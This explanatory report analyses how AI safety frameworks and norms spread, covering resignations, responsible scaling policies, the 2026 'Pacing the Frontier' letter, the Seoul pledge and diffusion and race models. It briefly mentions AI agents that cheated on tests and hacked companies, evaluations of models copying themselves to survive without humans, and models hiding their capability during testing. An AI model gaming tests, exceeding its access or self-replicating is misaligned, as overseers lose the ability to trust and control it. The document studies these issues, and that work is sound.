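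Resignations continued at both OpenAI and Anthropic. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI nomina Paul Christiano nel comitato sicurezza modelli* reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic in September, arguing that companies were racing towards superhuman AI without the means to control it. David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, explained his resignation in The Atlantic in early October. Constantin reports that Robinson argued OpenAI's habit of learning by trial and error was no longer good enough. Robinson wanted AI companies to copy nuclear power plants, which use layers of backup so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster.

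OpenAI responded to Robinson by listing measures it was already taking, including tighter security, better monitoring and more work with outside testers. His resignation therefore does not appear to have led to a new practice, at least at first. The Astra launch was shelved in the same week, but the failed safety tests are enough to explain that.

Public resignations are easy to count, so they may seem more important than they are. If a researcher persuades a manager to delay a model, outsiders will usually see only the delay, and the company may attribute it to a test result. The threat of resignations can also change a company's decision without anyone leaving. If Freedman is right that more researchers would have left OpenAI without its training pause, those who stayed may have had the most influence on that decision.

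## People and groups who promote new safety norms

Staff who resign, or threaten to, are usually trying to change one company, while norm entrepreneurs try to change what a whole industry considers acceptable. Two of their efforts in AI are well documented publicly. One produced the first safety framework in 2023, and the other is a July 2026 letter about slowing AI development.

### The life cycle of a norm

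In 1998 the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described how norms spread among countries. They defined a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, and divided its development into three stages.

A norm emerges when the people who promote it, called norm entrepreneurs, persuade a few actors to adopt it. After the battle of Solferino in 1859, for example, the Swiss banker Henry Dunant campaigned for armies to treat medics and the wounded as neutral, and helped found what became the Red Cross. Norm entrepreneurs need an organisation to work from, and their choice of words matters. Opponents of female genital mutilation made little progress while people called it female circumcision.

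If enough actors adopt a norm, it reaches a tipping point and then cascades, as others follow because they want to belong, look legitimate and be well thought of. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that tipping rarely happens before about a third of countries have adopted a norm, and that some countries' support matters more than others'. Campaigners for women's suffrage took from 1848 to 1930 to persuade twenty countries. About 48 more followed in the next twenty years, even where there was no domestic pressure.

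In the last stage, internalisation, people stop arguing about the norm and follow it out of habit.

| Stage | What the theory predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Emergence | The first adopters act after advocates have worked on them | Organisations adopt the practice independently, or only after accidents of their own |
| Cascade | Adoption speeds up after the tipping point, and later adopters need less local pressure | Adoption stays slow, or each later adopter waits for a law or an accident |
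| Internalisation | Adopters follow the norm without debate, even when it is expensive | Adopters reopen the question and drop the practice when it becomes expensive |

The theory is hard to refute. Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledge that they cannot predict when a norm will reach its tipping point, so anyone can describe a norm that has failed to spread as still emerging. The theory is also harder to apply to AI developers than to countries. A third of a dozen frontier developers is only four companies, so one company's decision can look like a trend.

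### The if-then promise

A safety framework rests on a conditional promise: if a model has a certain dangerous ability, the developer will delay release or further development until certain safeguards are in place. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023 while working at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, set out the reasoning in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024).

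Karnofsky's main example is a model that could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. He imagines an attacker with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no specialist experience. Suppose the model's advice would give that person a substantial chance of success, such as more than 10%. The developer may then release the model only in ways that would reliably stop a determined user from getting the advice. It must also store the weights so securely that terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should not release the model or even keep it.

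Nobody can run the ideal uplift trial, in which novices would try to build real weapons, so developers mostly use easier tasks, such as questions about biology. A model that does badly on these would probably be a poor adviser, but a model could also do well and still be a poor adviser. Karnofsky therefore suggests applying the safeguards once a model seems to be approaching the threshold.

A conditional promise to pause can appeal to people who disagree about how dangerous AI is. Suppose a pause would cost a company $1 billion. A manager who sees a 2% chance of ever having to pause would expect the promise to cost $20 million. A colleague who puts the chance at 50% would expect it to cost $500 million but also to prevent much more harm, so both might agree to it.

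This also makes the promise easy to break, since the company bears most of the burden only when it has to follow through. Anthropic dropped its unilateral pause pledge in 2026, and the blogger Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Karnofsky himself argued for the change.

### From proposal to first adopter

The entrepreneurs gave companies a template. ARC Evals, the team that later became METR, published it on 26 September 2023 in METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). A good policy would state:

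- which dangerous abilities would make it unsafe to continue
- which protections the company needs
- how it will test for early warning signs
- whether it will pause if its protections fall behind
- how others can check that it keeps its promises.

ARC Evals supplied sample wording for each part. It also suggested an escape clause that would let a developer continue if it had tried everything else and believed its rivals' work was unacceptably dangerous. The developer would have to tell its staff, its board and the government that its own work was no longer safe.

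Anthropic had published its policy a week earlier, on 19 September, so the persuasion must have happened in private. Karnofsky wrote in *We're Not Ready* that October that he had spent much of the previous few months trying to get such policies adopted. Anthropic wrote in the policy that it followed the spirit of the framework Paul Christiano and ARC Evals were developing. Anthropic had also consulted them on its tests of whether a model could copy itself and survive without human help. This specific acknowledgement, made at the time, is strong evidence that the people promoting such policies influenced Anthropic's.

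Anthropic was probably easy to persuade. Its founders had left OpenAI partly over safety, and Christiano was a former colleague. Karnofsky disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. Anthropic's decision is therefore weak evidence of whether the same people could have persuaded a reluctant company.

The entrepreneurs also named the practice "responsible scaling", which implied that a company could keep building more powerful models if it was careful. An Anthropic employee tried to win over people who wanted AI development to stop, arguing in *RSPs are pauses done right* that pause campaigners lacked a coherent policy and that responsible scaling policies (RSPs) were a concrete first step. Some readers worried that ARC Evals was offering companies' promises as a replacement for regulation. A month after publication,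 ARC Evals added a statement that it did not intend this.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework later used the same basic structure of thresholds and safeguards under different names.

Many experts already supported testing models for dangerous abilities, and pausing if necessary, before advocates put these ideas into a document that companies could adopt. *Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 proposal for developers to coordinate pauses based on such tests, cites a survey of 51 experts. In that survey, 98% agreed that companies should run these tests, and 93% agreed that companies should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous abilities.

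In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic welcomed the British government's support for such policies and said it wanted all frontier developers to adopt them. Britain was due to host an AI safety summit that November, which gave companies a political reason to have something to present. Anthropic's chief executive used the summit to promote the policies to companies and countries, according to *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*.

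Anthropic might still have written some kind of safety policy in 2023 without ARC Evals, but it would probably have come later and looked different. Neither organization cited an accident as the reason for the new policies, which is decent evidence that people and groups who promote new norms can change a company's practice without an accident.

### The Pacing the Frontier letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, employees of frontier AI companies published a short statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. The nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI helped organise it, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

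The signatories wrote that leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then become too fast for people to understand or control the results. They said society might need more time, but competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They therefore asked the US government to support international work on the technology and rules that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development."

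In *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir (2026) posted a copy of the letter's launch-day list of 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of the signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. They included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by Zvi, quotes an estimate, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, that about 10% of Anthropic's employees and 3% of OpenAI's had signed by the evening of the launch. Both companies endorsed the letter within about a day.

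Nobody who signed or endorsed the letter promised to slow down, and the letter contains no threshold, deadline or description of the tools. Even the lowest level of adoption, announcing a practice, requires a company to say what it will do, and OpenAI said only that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan (2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*) that the signatories he had talked to wanted to be able to have a pause later but did not want one now.

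The signatories agreed on preparing for a slowdown, but their published comments show large disagreements about whether to have one. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he thought a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban.

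The break-in probably helped the letter gain support but did not inspire the idea. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that on 4 June Anthropic had already called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. The letter is about automated research and does not mention the break-in, so its proposed remedy does not closely match the failure. The organisers may well have started before 21 July, since they needed time to agree on the text and collect more than a thousand signatures. Still, Nolan reports widespread alarm inside the companies after the break-in, which may have made people more willing to sign.

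### Whose interests does the letter serve?

The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that some critics see the letter as an attempt by leading companies to protect themselves from new competitors. Altman lent this criticism some support when he told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language. Employees may sincerely support a norm that also benefits their employer, so their sincerity would not prove the critics wrong.

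The effect on competition would depend on who had to slow down. Leading developers would keep their lead if everyone slowed equally, but other companies could catch up if the slowdown applied only to the most advanced models. The letter does not specify either approach.

The signatures from 62 Meta employees are harder to explain by company interest, because their chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, seemed to dislike what they were supporting. On the day that Meta's chief scientist signed, Zuckerberg complained that his rivals' discourse was full of doom and said that tightly controlling AI would mean abandoning the company's values.

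Another complaint is that signing commits signatories to very little. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, pointed out that company leaders who wanted to slow down could do so. The signatories answer that a company acting alone would lose ground to less careful rivals. This is a reasonable reason not to stop completely, but Amodei could have offered to slow Anthropic down if its main rivals agreed to do the same. Such an offer would have required little of Anthropic until the others accepted, and would have been much better evidence of commitment. Competition law may partly explain why nobody made one, since some signatories mentioned it as an obstacle to coordination.

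The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American companies slowed down. An international agreement is meant to solve this problem, and some experts told Nolan it could resemble nuclear arms control, with each side verifying the other's restraint. The letter does not explain how to get China to agree.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction, thought the letter was far too mild. He wanted it to say that society may need the option to stop before automated research accelerates out of control. Zvi agreed with Soares' version but argued that the word "stop" would have greatly reduced the number of signatures. An earlier open letter used stronger language, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was scientific consensus on safety and strong public support.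 More than 50,000 people signed it, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*. Two of the companies that would have to slow down supported the milder letter.

A statement that takes little effort can still make a norm harder to ignore. As evidence of a norm, Finnemore and Sikkink look for actors who feel obliged to justify themselves. The United States, for example, explained why it needed land mines in Korea, an explanation that would have been unnecessary if nobody had expected countries to give them up. In August, Anthropic similarly explained why it did not need to pause its most capable models. This is only weak evidence that a norm was forming, because OpenAI's pause had also put pressure on Anthropic to explain itself.

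### Do entrepreneurs cause change or supply a ready-made answer?

Norm entrepreneurs may persuade companies to do something new, or they may have a proposal ready when an incident makes companies look for one. Finnemore and Sikkink's theory allows for both, since they expect wars and economic crises to prompt a search for new norms. The first safety framework seems to have resulted more from persuasion, aided by government interest.

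For coordinated pausing, by contrast, having a detailed proposal was not enough. One existed in 2023, but almost three years later the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* wrote that the world still lacked the tools to do it.

The incidents of 2026 increased demand for a pacing agreement. On 3 September, five state legislators behind AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California cited agents that had cheated on tests and hacked companies. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called on frontier companies to negotiate a pacing agreement immediately and let third parties verify it. The companies' employees had earlier asked the government to lead, but the legislators expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

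People who promote safety norms can also influence developers years later. In August 2026, OpenAI applied an existing rule for Critical models to Astra, so it did not have to invent one during a crisis. The rule had the same if-then structure that ARC Evals and Karnofsky had promoted in 2023.

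## Models of how practices spread, tested on safety frameworks

In September 2023 Anthropic was the only AI developer with a published safety framework, and by March 2025 twelve developers had one. Social scientists' models of how a practice spreads differ on whether later adopters mainly copy earlier ones, respond to outside pressure, or come to share a profession's idea of good conduct. The twelve publication dates allow a small test of these models.

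### Imitation, thresholds and conformity

Frank Bass, an American marketing scholar, published his model in 1969 to forecast sales of new household goods such as televisions. He assumed that people buy a new product either because of outside influences, such as advertising, or because other people already have it. The same equation can describe organisations adopting a practice:

new adopters per period = (p + q·N/M) × (M − N)

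- M is the number of organisations that might ever adopt the practice.
- N is the number that have adopted it so far.
- p is the strength of outside influence.
- q is the strength of imitation.

The first bracket is the chance that any one remaining organisation adopts during the period, and the second is the number of organisations remaining.

Suppose that 20 developers might publish a framework and five have done so, with p = 0.02 and q = 0.1 a month. These values are made up for illustration. Outside influence gives each remaining developer a 2% chance of publishing in the next month, and imitation adds 0.1 × 5/20, or 2.5 percentage points. The equation then gives (0.02 + 0.025) × 15 = 0.675 new adopters a month, or about two every three months.

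Adoption in this model starts slowly, speeds up as examples accumulate, and slows again when few organisations are left. With the values above, it peaks at 0.72 adoptions a month, when eight organisations have adopted. The model assumes that M, p and q stay constant and that all the remaining organisations are equally likely to adopt. This simplification is reasonable for millions of television buyers, whose differences average out, but poor for 20 companies.

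In the sociologist Mark Granovetter's 1978 threshold model, each person or organisation acts once a certain number of others have acted, and this number varies between them. Suppose ten developers have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The first publishes a safety framework without any example to follow, which is enough for the second to publish, and this continues until all ten have published. If the second developer's threshold were 2 instead of 1, the first would still publish but nobody would follow, even though the group is almost identical. Granovetter concluded that the outcome is weak evidence of how willing the typical member was.

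Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked a different question in *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), which was why organisations in the same line of work become so similar. They described three causes:

- Coercion includes laws, but also softer pressure from governments and other organisations that a company depends on.
- Imitation is most likely when managers are unsure what works, so they copy an organisation that seems successful or respectable.
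- Shared professional standards develop when staff at different organisations have similar training, change jobs within the field and go to the same meetings.

DiMaggio and Powell gave no equation, so their theory cannot forecast how many developers will publish in a given month. Unlike the other two models, it predicts that organisations may adopt a practice to look legitimate, whether or not it helps them do their work. In that case, the documents would be more alike than the work behind them is.

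### The Seoul pledge and the twelve dates

On 21 May 2024, sixteen companies signed a pledge at an AI summit in Seoul. Its text, the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), contains eight commitments. The signatories promised to assess the risks of their most advanced models, set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and explain how they would stay below them. They promised not to develop or release a model whose risks they could not reduce enough, and to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France. The pledge was voluntary and set no penalty for missing the date.

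Four more companies (Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI) had joined by 7 February 2025, according to MLex (2025). The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, gives the deadline as 10 February.

Three frameworks came before the pledge. Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs in 2023, and Google DeepMind announced its own four days before the Seoul summit in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024). NAVER (2024), a South Korean internet company, announced its framework less than a month after the summit. Some lists may date NAVER's framework later because the English version came out on 7 August.

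| Developer | First framework | Basis for the date |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19 September 2023 | Company announcement |
| OpenAI | 18 December 2023 | Date on the document |
| Google DeepMind | 17 May 2024 | Company announcement |
| Naver | 17 June 2024 | Company announcement |
| Magic | 2024, day uncertain | METR mentioned it in a 2024 comparison |
| Meta | 3 February 2025 | Company announcement |
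| G42 | About 6 February 2025 | Apparent upload time in the file's address |
| Amazon | About 7 to 9 February 2025 | File name |
| Microsoft | Probably by 19 February 2025 | The Midas Project commented on its thresholds that day |
| Cohere | February 2025 | File name |
| xAI | By 20 February 2025, as a draft | File name |
| Nvidia | By March 2025 | METR included it in a March comparison |

Of the last seven, only Meta (2025) has a firm date from a company announcement. The file names and addresses come from the links in METR's March 2025 comparison, and a company may have prepared a file some days before or after it first published the text. Nvidia was probably the last of the twelve. An earlier copy of METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, includes xAI's draft but still lists Nvidia as having no framework.

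The table is consistent with a separate count. Bengio and colleagues found in their second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) that at least twelve companies had published or announced frameworks, more than half of them in 2025. Seven of the twelve frameworks in the table date from that year.

Six signatories had published nothing of the kind, according to METR: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in Abu Dhabi. IBM had summarised its existing rules for AI, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight signatories that broke the promise, presumably because it includes IBM and Samsung.

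### Why a deadline fits better than imitation

Six developers published their first frameworks around the Paris summit: Meta, G42, Amazon, Microsoft, Cohere and xAI. Five frameworks already existed, so the worked example above applies and gives 0.675 new adopters for that month. If each of the 15 remaining signatories had an independent 4.5% chance of publishing that month, the probability of six or more doing so would be about 1 in 34,000.

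This probability depends on made-up values, but changing the value for imitation would not make the model fit. For imitation to produce six adopters in February 2025, q would have to be about 1.5, fifteen times the illustrative value. The equation would then give almost two new adopters in the first month after Anthropic published, and frameworks would have spread to most of the industry well before February 2025. OpenAI actually took three months, and Google DeepMind took another five.

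The imitation model also fits the months after the summit poorly. With twelve adopters and the original values, the equation gives between four and five more by December 2025, but METR still counted twelve that month. Adoption nearly stopped after the deadline passed, even though developers had more examples to copy than before.

The Bass model can include a deadline if p can change over time. Raising p from 0.02 to 0.375 for one month produces six adopters. The companies and governments had chosen the deadline almost nine months earlier, so someone could have used it to predict the burst. Without a date set in advance, this would be a poor explanation, because anyone can fit a burst by raising p after the fact.

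Two developers that already had frameworks also acted that week. Google DeepMind released a revised version on 4 February, according to Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025), and OpenAI (2025) prepared a report for the Paris summit on its progress on earlier promises. Since neither company was adopting its first framework, the summit is a more natural explanation for the timing than imitation of other developers.

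Other deadlines have had similar effects, though the evidence is thinner. In *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, the UK government encouraged developers to publish their safety policies before its November 2023 summit, and Anthropic published its policy about six weeks before the summit. The Future of Life Institute reports that five American developers published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union approached.

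Another possible explanation is that all these companies needed a framework because their models became dangerous at about the same time, but this seems unlikely for companies as different as Cohere, which sells AI to businesses, and xAI. That reason did not apply to Nvidia, which wrote in the August 2025 version of its *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) that it was not currently developing frontier models.

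### Where imitation may still have mattered

Companies may have imitated one another when they signed the pledge. A developer that would publish a framework only if ten others did had no reason to publish in June 2024, when it could see four frameworks, or at most five. At Seoul, however, it could promise to publish alongside fifteen other companies. If it trusted them, their promises would meet its threshold at once, and the deadline would determine when it acted. Granovetter's model combined with a deadline would explain both the size of the burst and the long wait before it.

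The threshold model without a deadline does not explain the wait well. A developer with a threshold of five should have started work once the fifth framework appeared in 2024. Writing a framework takes time, which would explain some delay, but six companies are unlikely to have finished within the same few weeks unless something coordinated them.

The deadline does not explain which companies kept the promise. Nine of the eleven American signatories published a framework, but none of the three Chinese ones did. MiniMax and 01.AI signed late, which left them little time before the summit, but Nvidia signed when they did and published within weeks. All six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for AI safety, published one, compared with six of the other fourteen signatories.

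DiMaggio and Powell's third cause, shared professional standards, may explain part of this difference. Developers had plenty of help writing frameworks. Britain's AI Security Institute arranged a conference near San Francisco for 21 and 22 November 2024, where the signatories' experts could discuss framework design with outside researchers. *Emerging practices in frontier AI safety frameworks*, by Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, summarised current thinking on how to write one. METR offers example drafts and direct assistance in its *Published company policies*. SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' risk management, helped write G42's framework, as its researchers disclose in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025).

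A company whose staff already knew these people would have found it easier to produce an acceptable document by February. But the forum's members are also among the largest American developers, with more staff to write policies and more critics watching them. Their size might explain their record just as well as their professional contacts do.

### Why twelve cases cannot settle the matter

The test has fewer independent observations than appear in the table. If one deadline prompted the six February frameworks, they count as one event when testing the deadline explanation. The five earlier frameworks, the February group and Nvidia's framework then make seven observations. The Bass model has three unknown values, and many combinations of them could fit such a short history.

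The number of possible adopters, M, is especially uncertain. Using the 20 signatories leaves out Alibaba and DeepSeek, which had neither signed the pledge nor published a framework, according to Stelling and colleagues. Setting M at 12 would make the model fit the lack of adopters after March 2025 perfectly, but only because that value comes from already knowing that adoption had stopped at twelve. It would also lower the predicted rate for February to about 0.43 a month, making the burst even harder to explain.

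There is no good comparison group either, because companies chose whether to sign the pledge, and those already inclined to publish a framework were probably more willing to sign. Magic, for example, published its framework before it joined the pledge.

Researchers have struggled to separate imitation from outside influence even with many more cases. In the 1950s, sociologists studied 125 American doctors who could prescribe a new antibiotic, tetracycline, and concluded that the doctors influenced one another. When Christophe Van den Bulte and Gary Lilien reanalysed the data in 2001 and included the drug companies' advertising, the apparent effect of imitation disappeared. A summit could mislead researchers in the same way, because it puts pressure on many companies at once and their responses can look like copying.

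Publication dates also don't show when a company decided to write a framework. Amazon might have decided to write one after reading Anthropic's in 2023 and used the summit only as a convenient launch date. Drafts, emails and meeting records could show whether this happened. The deadline probably determined when most of the later developers published, but without such records it is much less clear why they were willing to publish at all.

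### Did the form spread, or the content?

METR's comparisons help show what the later developers adopted. METR first identified nine elements that the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind shared, then checked whether the nine newer frameworks contained them. The table shows how many of the twelve frameworks contained each element.

| Element | March 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
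| A plan for updating the policy | 12 | 12 |
| Oversight inside or outside the company | 10 | 12 |
| Safeguards for released models | 11 | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | 9 |
| A schedule for testing | 9 | 9 |
| Conditions for halting release | 8 | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 7 | 8 |
| Testing that draws out a model's full ability | 7 | 7 |

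The overall format spread widely. By December, the twelve frameworks contained 89 of the 108 possible entries, or 82%. Meta, G42 and Microsoft had all nine elements, as did the three companies that METR started with. Naver and Nvidia had five and Cohere had four.

The comparison measures how closely the later frameworks resemble the first three, so it would miss a good idea that one of the later companies introduced. Some of the small changes between March and December may reflect METR's reading of the documents more than changes in the documents themselves. For instance, Cohere gained a mark for safeguards, although METR was still quoting from the first published version of Cohere's framework.

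Capability elicitation, which is testing that draws out a model's full ability, spread less well than anything else on the list. A quick test can make a dangerous model look harmless, because the model may refuse a question it could answer or fail a task it could do with better instructions or tools. Testers therefore have to work hard to get its best performance before they conclude that it is below a threshold. Otherwise, a developer could follow the rest of its framework exactly and still miss the danger.

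The frameworks of Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI and Nvidia did not include this element in either month. One likely reason is that thorough testing takes skilled staff and computing power, and may mainly show the company that it needs expensive safeguards. Outsiders can also spot a missing framework much more easily than tests that are too easy. A company that mostly wants to appear responsible would copy the visible parts first, as DiMaggio and Powell's theory suggests. The pattern does not prove that these companies had this motive, since a smaller developer may lack the expertise.

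Rules for halting development show more clearly how a promise lost content as it spread. At Seoul, every signatory agreed not to develop a model whose risks it could not keep below its thresholds, which could be the most expensive part of the pledge to keep. Amazon, Naver, Cohere and xAI published frameworks, as they had also promised, but METR found no conditions for halting development in them.

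An element that appears in two frameworks may not mean the same thing in both. METR counts xAI among the nine companies with capability thresholds, but xAI's framework describes thresholds that the company "may utilize". Stelling and colleagues report that the final version, released in August 2025, omitted specific capability thresholds that were in the draft. They also found that most companies used similarly flexible language for important decisions, such as whether to pause.

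The companies' frameworks also cover different dangers. Eleven of the twelve cover biological or chemical weapons in some form, but only six explicitly cover models that automate AI research, the danger behind the 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier*. Cohere's framework concentrates on risks to its business customers, such as malware, insecure code and illegal discrimination. Cohere rejected some of the other categories because it considered the research on them too immature. This may be a sensible choice for its products, but a count of companies with safety frameworks hides such differences.

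Nvidia's framework shows how a company can fit an older practice into the new format. Simkin and colleagues describe a general method for assessing product risks, which Nvidia says it could also apply to frontier models. The method scores each hazard from 1 to 64 by multiplying ratings for its likelihood, its severity and how hard it is to detect or predict. An ethics committee or similar independent body must approve the riskiest models. In the document's example, disinformation scores 49 before safeguards and 5 afterwards. No combination of the permitted ratings produces 49, so the example probably did not come from a real assessment.

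Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve companies had committed to a process for discovering kinds of risk that nobody had yet listed. Amazon and G42 came closest, by suggesting that people attacking their models might reveal new risks. The later companies may have copied this omission along with the format, or all the companies may have found the problem too hard. Either way, a company that closely followed the existing examples would have learned how to prepare for known risks but found very little on how to look for new ones.

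## How competition speeds up or holds back adoption

A company can publish a safety framework without losing customers, but following it can put the company at a disadvantage, because filters annoy some users and a pause gives rivals time to get ahead. Many people therefore fear a race to the bottom, in which companies weaken their safeguards to keep up with one another. Others hope for a race to the top, in which companies compete to be the safest.

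### A game with two firms

Suppose two firms sell similar AI models and each earns 10. Safeguards cost a firm 1. Each firm without safeguards creates an expected loss of 2 for itself and 2 for its rival, since an accident at one would damage trust in the other. If only one firm adopts safeguards, it also loses 3 in sales to its rival, perhaps because its model refuses more requests.

If both firms adopt, each gets 10 − 1 = 9. If neither does, each gets 10 − 2 − 2 = 6. A lone adopter gets 10 − 1 − 2 − 3 = 4, while its rival gets 10 − 2 + 3 = 11. If customers instead reward the lone adopter with 3 in sales taken from its rival, the adopter gets 10 and the rival gets 5.

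| A firm's earnings | If its rival adopts | If its rival does not |
|---|---|---|
| Customers punish a lone adopter: firm adopts | 9 | 4 |
| Customers punish a lone adopter: firm does not | 11 | 6 |
| Customers reward a lone adopter: firm adopts | 9 | 10 |
| Customers reward a lone adopter: firm does not | 5 | 6 |

When customers punish a lone adopter, each firm earns 2 more without safeguards, whatever its rival does. Neither adopts, so each earns 6, although each would earn 9 if both adopted. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If only the customers' response changes, so that they reward a lone adopter, each firm earns 4 more with safeguards and both adopt.

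A firm may adopt safeguards even if customers don't reward safety. Suppose safeguards cost a firm 1 and save it an expected loss of 2. It will adopt them even if its competitors don't, as long as this loses it less than 1 in sales. But if the firm bore less of the harm, so that safeguards saved it only 0.5, it would adopt them only if customers rewarded it with more than 0.5. Lawsuits that make developers pay for harm to other people can therefore encourage adoption even if customers don't care about safety.

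Firms that compete repeatedly can also punish each other for skipping safeguards. Suppose each firm adopts safeguards until its rival skips them, then never adopts them again. A firm that skips them first gains 2 in that round (11 instead of 9) but loses 3 in every later round (6 instead of 9). Skipping them is not worth it if the chance of another round is always at least 40%. The threat of punishment works only if the firms can see each other's safeguards, and it fails if they expect one of them to win the race for good.

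### Racing to build the first powerful AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first AI, which one team wins permanently. Each of n teams has an ability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus safety wins. Its AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

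A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with no enmity does not mind who wins. At e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When no team knows anyone's ability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety level, s, by a tiny amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and if it would have won anyway, the cut only makes disaster more likely. The gain and loss balance when s = µ/(e × n). If that comes to more than 1, the team chooses full safety.

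The other two cases are a team that knows only its own ability and a race in which everyone knows everyone's. With µ = 2, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any ability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

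In this model, disaster becomes more likely with more teams, more enmity between them and, surprisingly, more information. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a stronger reason to take risks than one that knows nothing about the teams' abilities. However, adding teams can slightly lower the risk of disaster if ability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own ability. In that case, only weak teams take chances, and a weak team rarely beats many others.

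The result about information raises a concern about safety frameworks, since developers that follow them often publish what their AI systems can do. But the teams in this model learn about one another's ability, not one another's safeguards, and knowing that a rival is being careful could have the opposite effect.

### When rivals can cooperate

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, asked when companies would invest in safety if they expected others to do the same. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. They list five conditions that make cooperation more likely:

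- high trust: each company thinks the others will probably cooperate
- shared upside: companies gain a lot if they all cooperate
- low exposure: a company loses little if it cooperates and others do not
- low advantage: a company gains little by cheating while others cooperate
- shared downside: companies lose a lot if nobody cooperates.

In the two-firm game, trust in a rival is not enough to make adopting safeguards worthwhile. If the rival adopts with probability p and customers punish a lone adopter, a firm's expected payoff is 9p + 4(1 − p), or 4 + 5p, if it adopts and 11p + 6(1 − p), or 6 + 5p, if it does not. Adopting is therefore worse by 2 for any value of p, even when the firm is certain that its rival will adopt (p = 1).

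Now suppose a regulator fines a firm 3 if it lacks safeguards that its rival has. Cheating while the rival has safeguards then earns 8 instead of 11, and adopting is the better choice if p, the probability that the rival adopts, is more than two-thirds. Once the advantage of cheating is small enough, a firm's choice depends on whether it trusts its rival, so evidence that a company is keeping its word becomes valuable.

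Askell and colleagues also asked why drug companies, which gain from reaching the market early, have not raced to the bottom on safety. They attributed this to regulation, liability and customers, which make drug companies pay for more of the harm they cause. They thought these pressures were weaker in AI, partly because buyers cannot easily judge how safe a model is.

### Where the models may mislead

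All of these models assume that being first is valuable. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be, since a later entrant can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. They also admit that sorting companies into those that cooperate and those that cheat is too simple, because a company may invest in safety to any degree, neglect it unintentionally, or honestly disagree about what it promised.

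Another weakness is that Armstrong and colleagues assume a disaster harms all firms equally. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out, they set every firm's payoff in a disaster to zero. Many AI accidents, however, harm one company much more than its rivals. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), unsafe firms move faster but bear the disaster themselves, and in any round customers may find out that they are unsafe and refuse to buy from them. A firm may therefore benefit from being cautious.

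How harms add up also depends on the type of danger. In the two-firm game, one firm's safeguards halve the total loss. That assumption is reasonable for accidents inside each company but less so for misuse, because a criminal can choose the model with the weakest filter.

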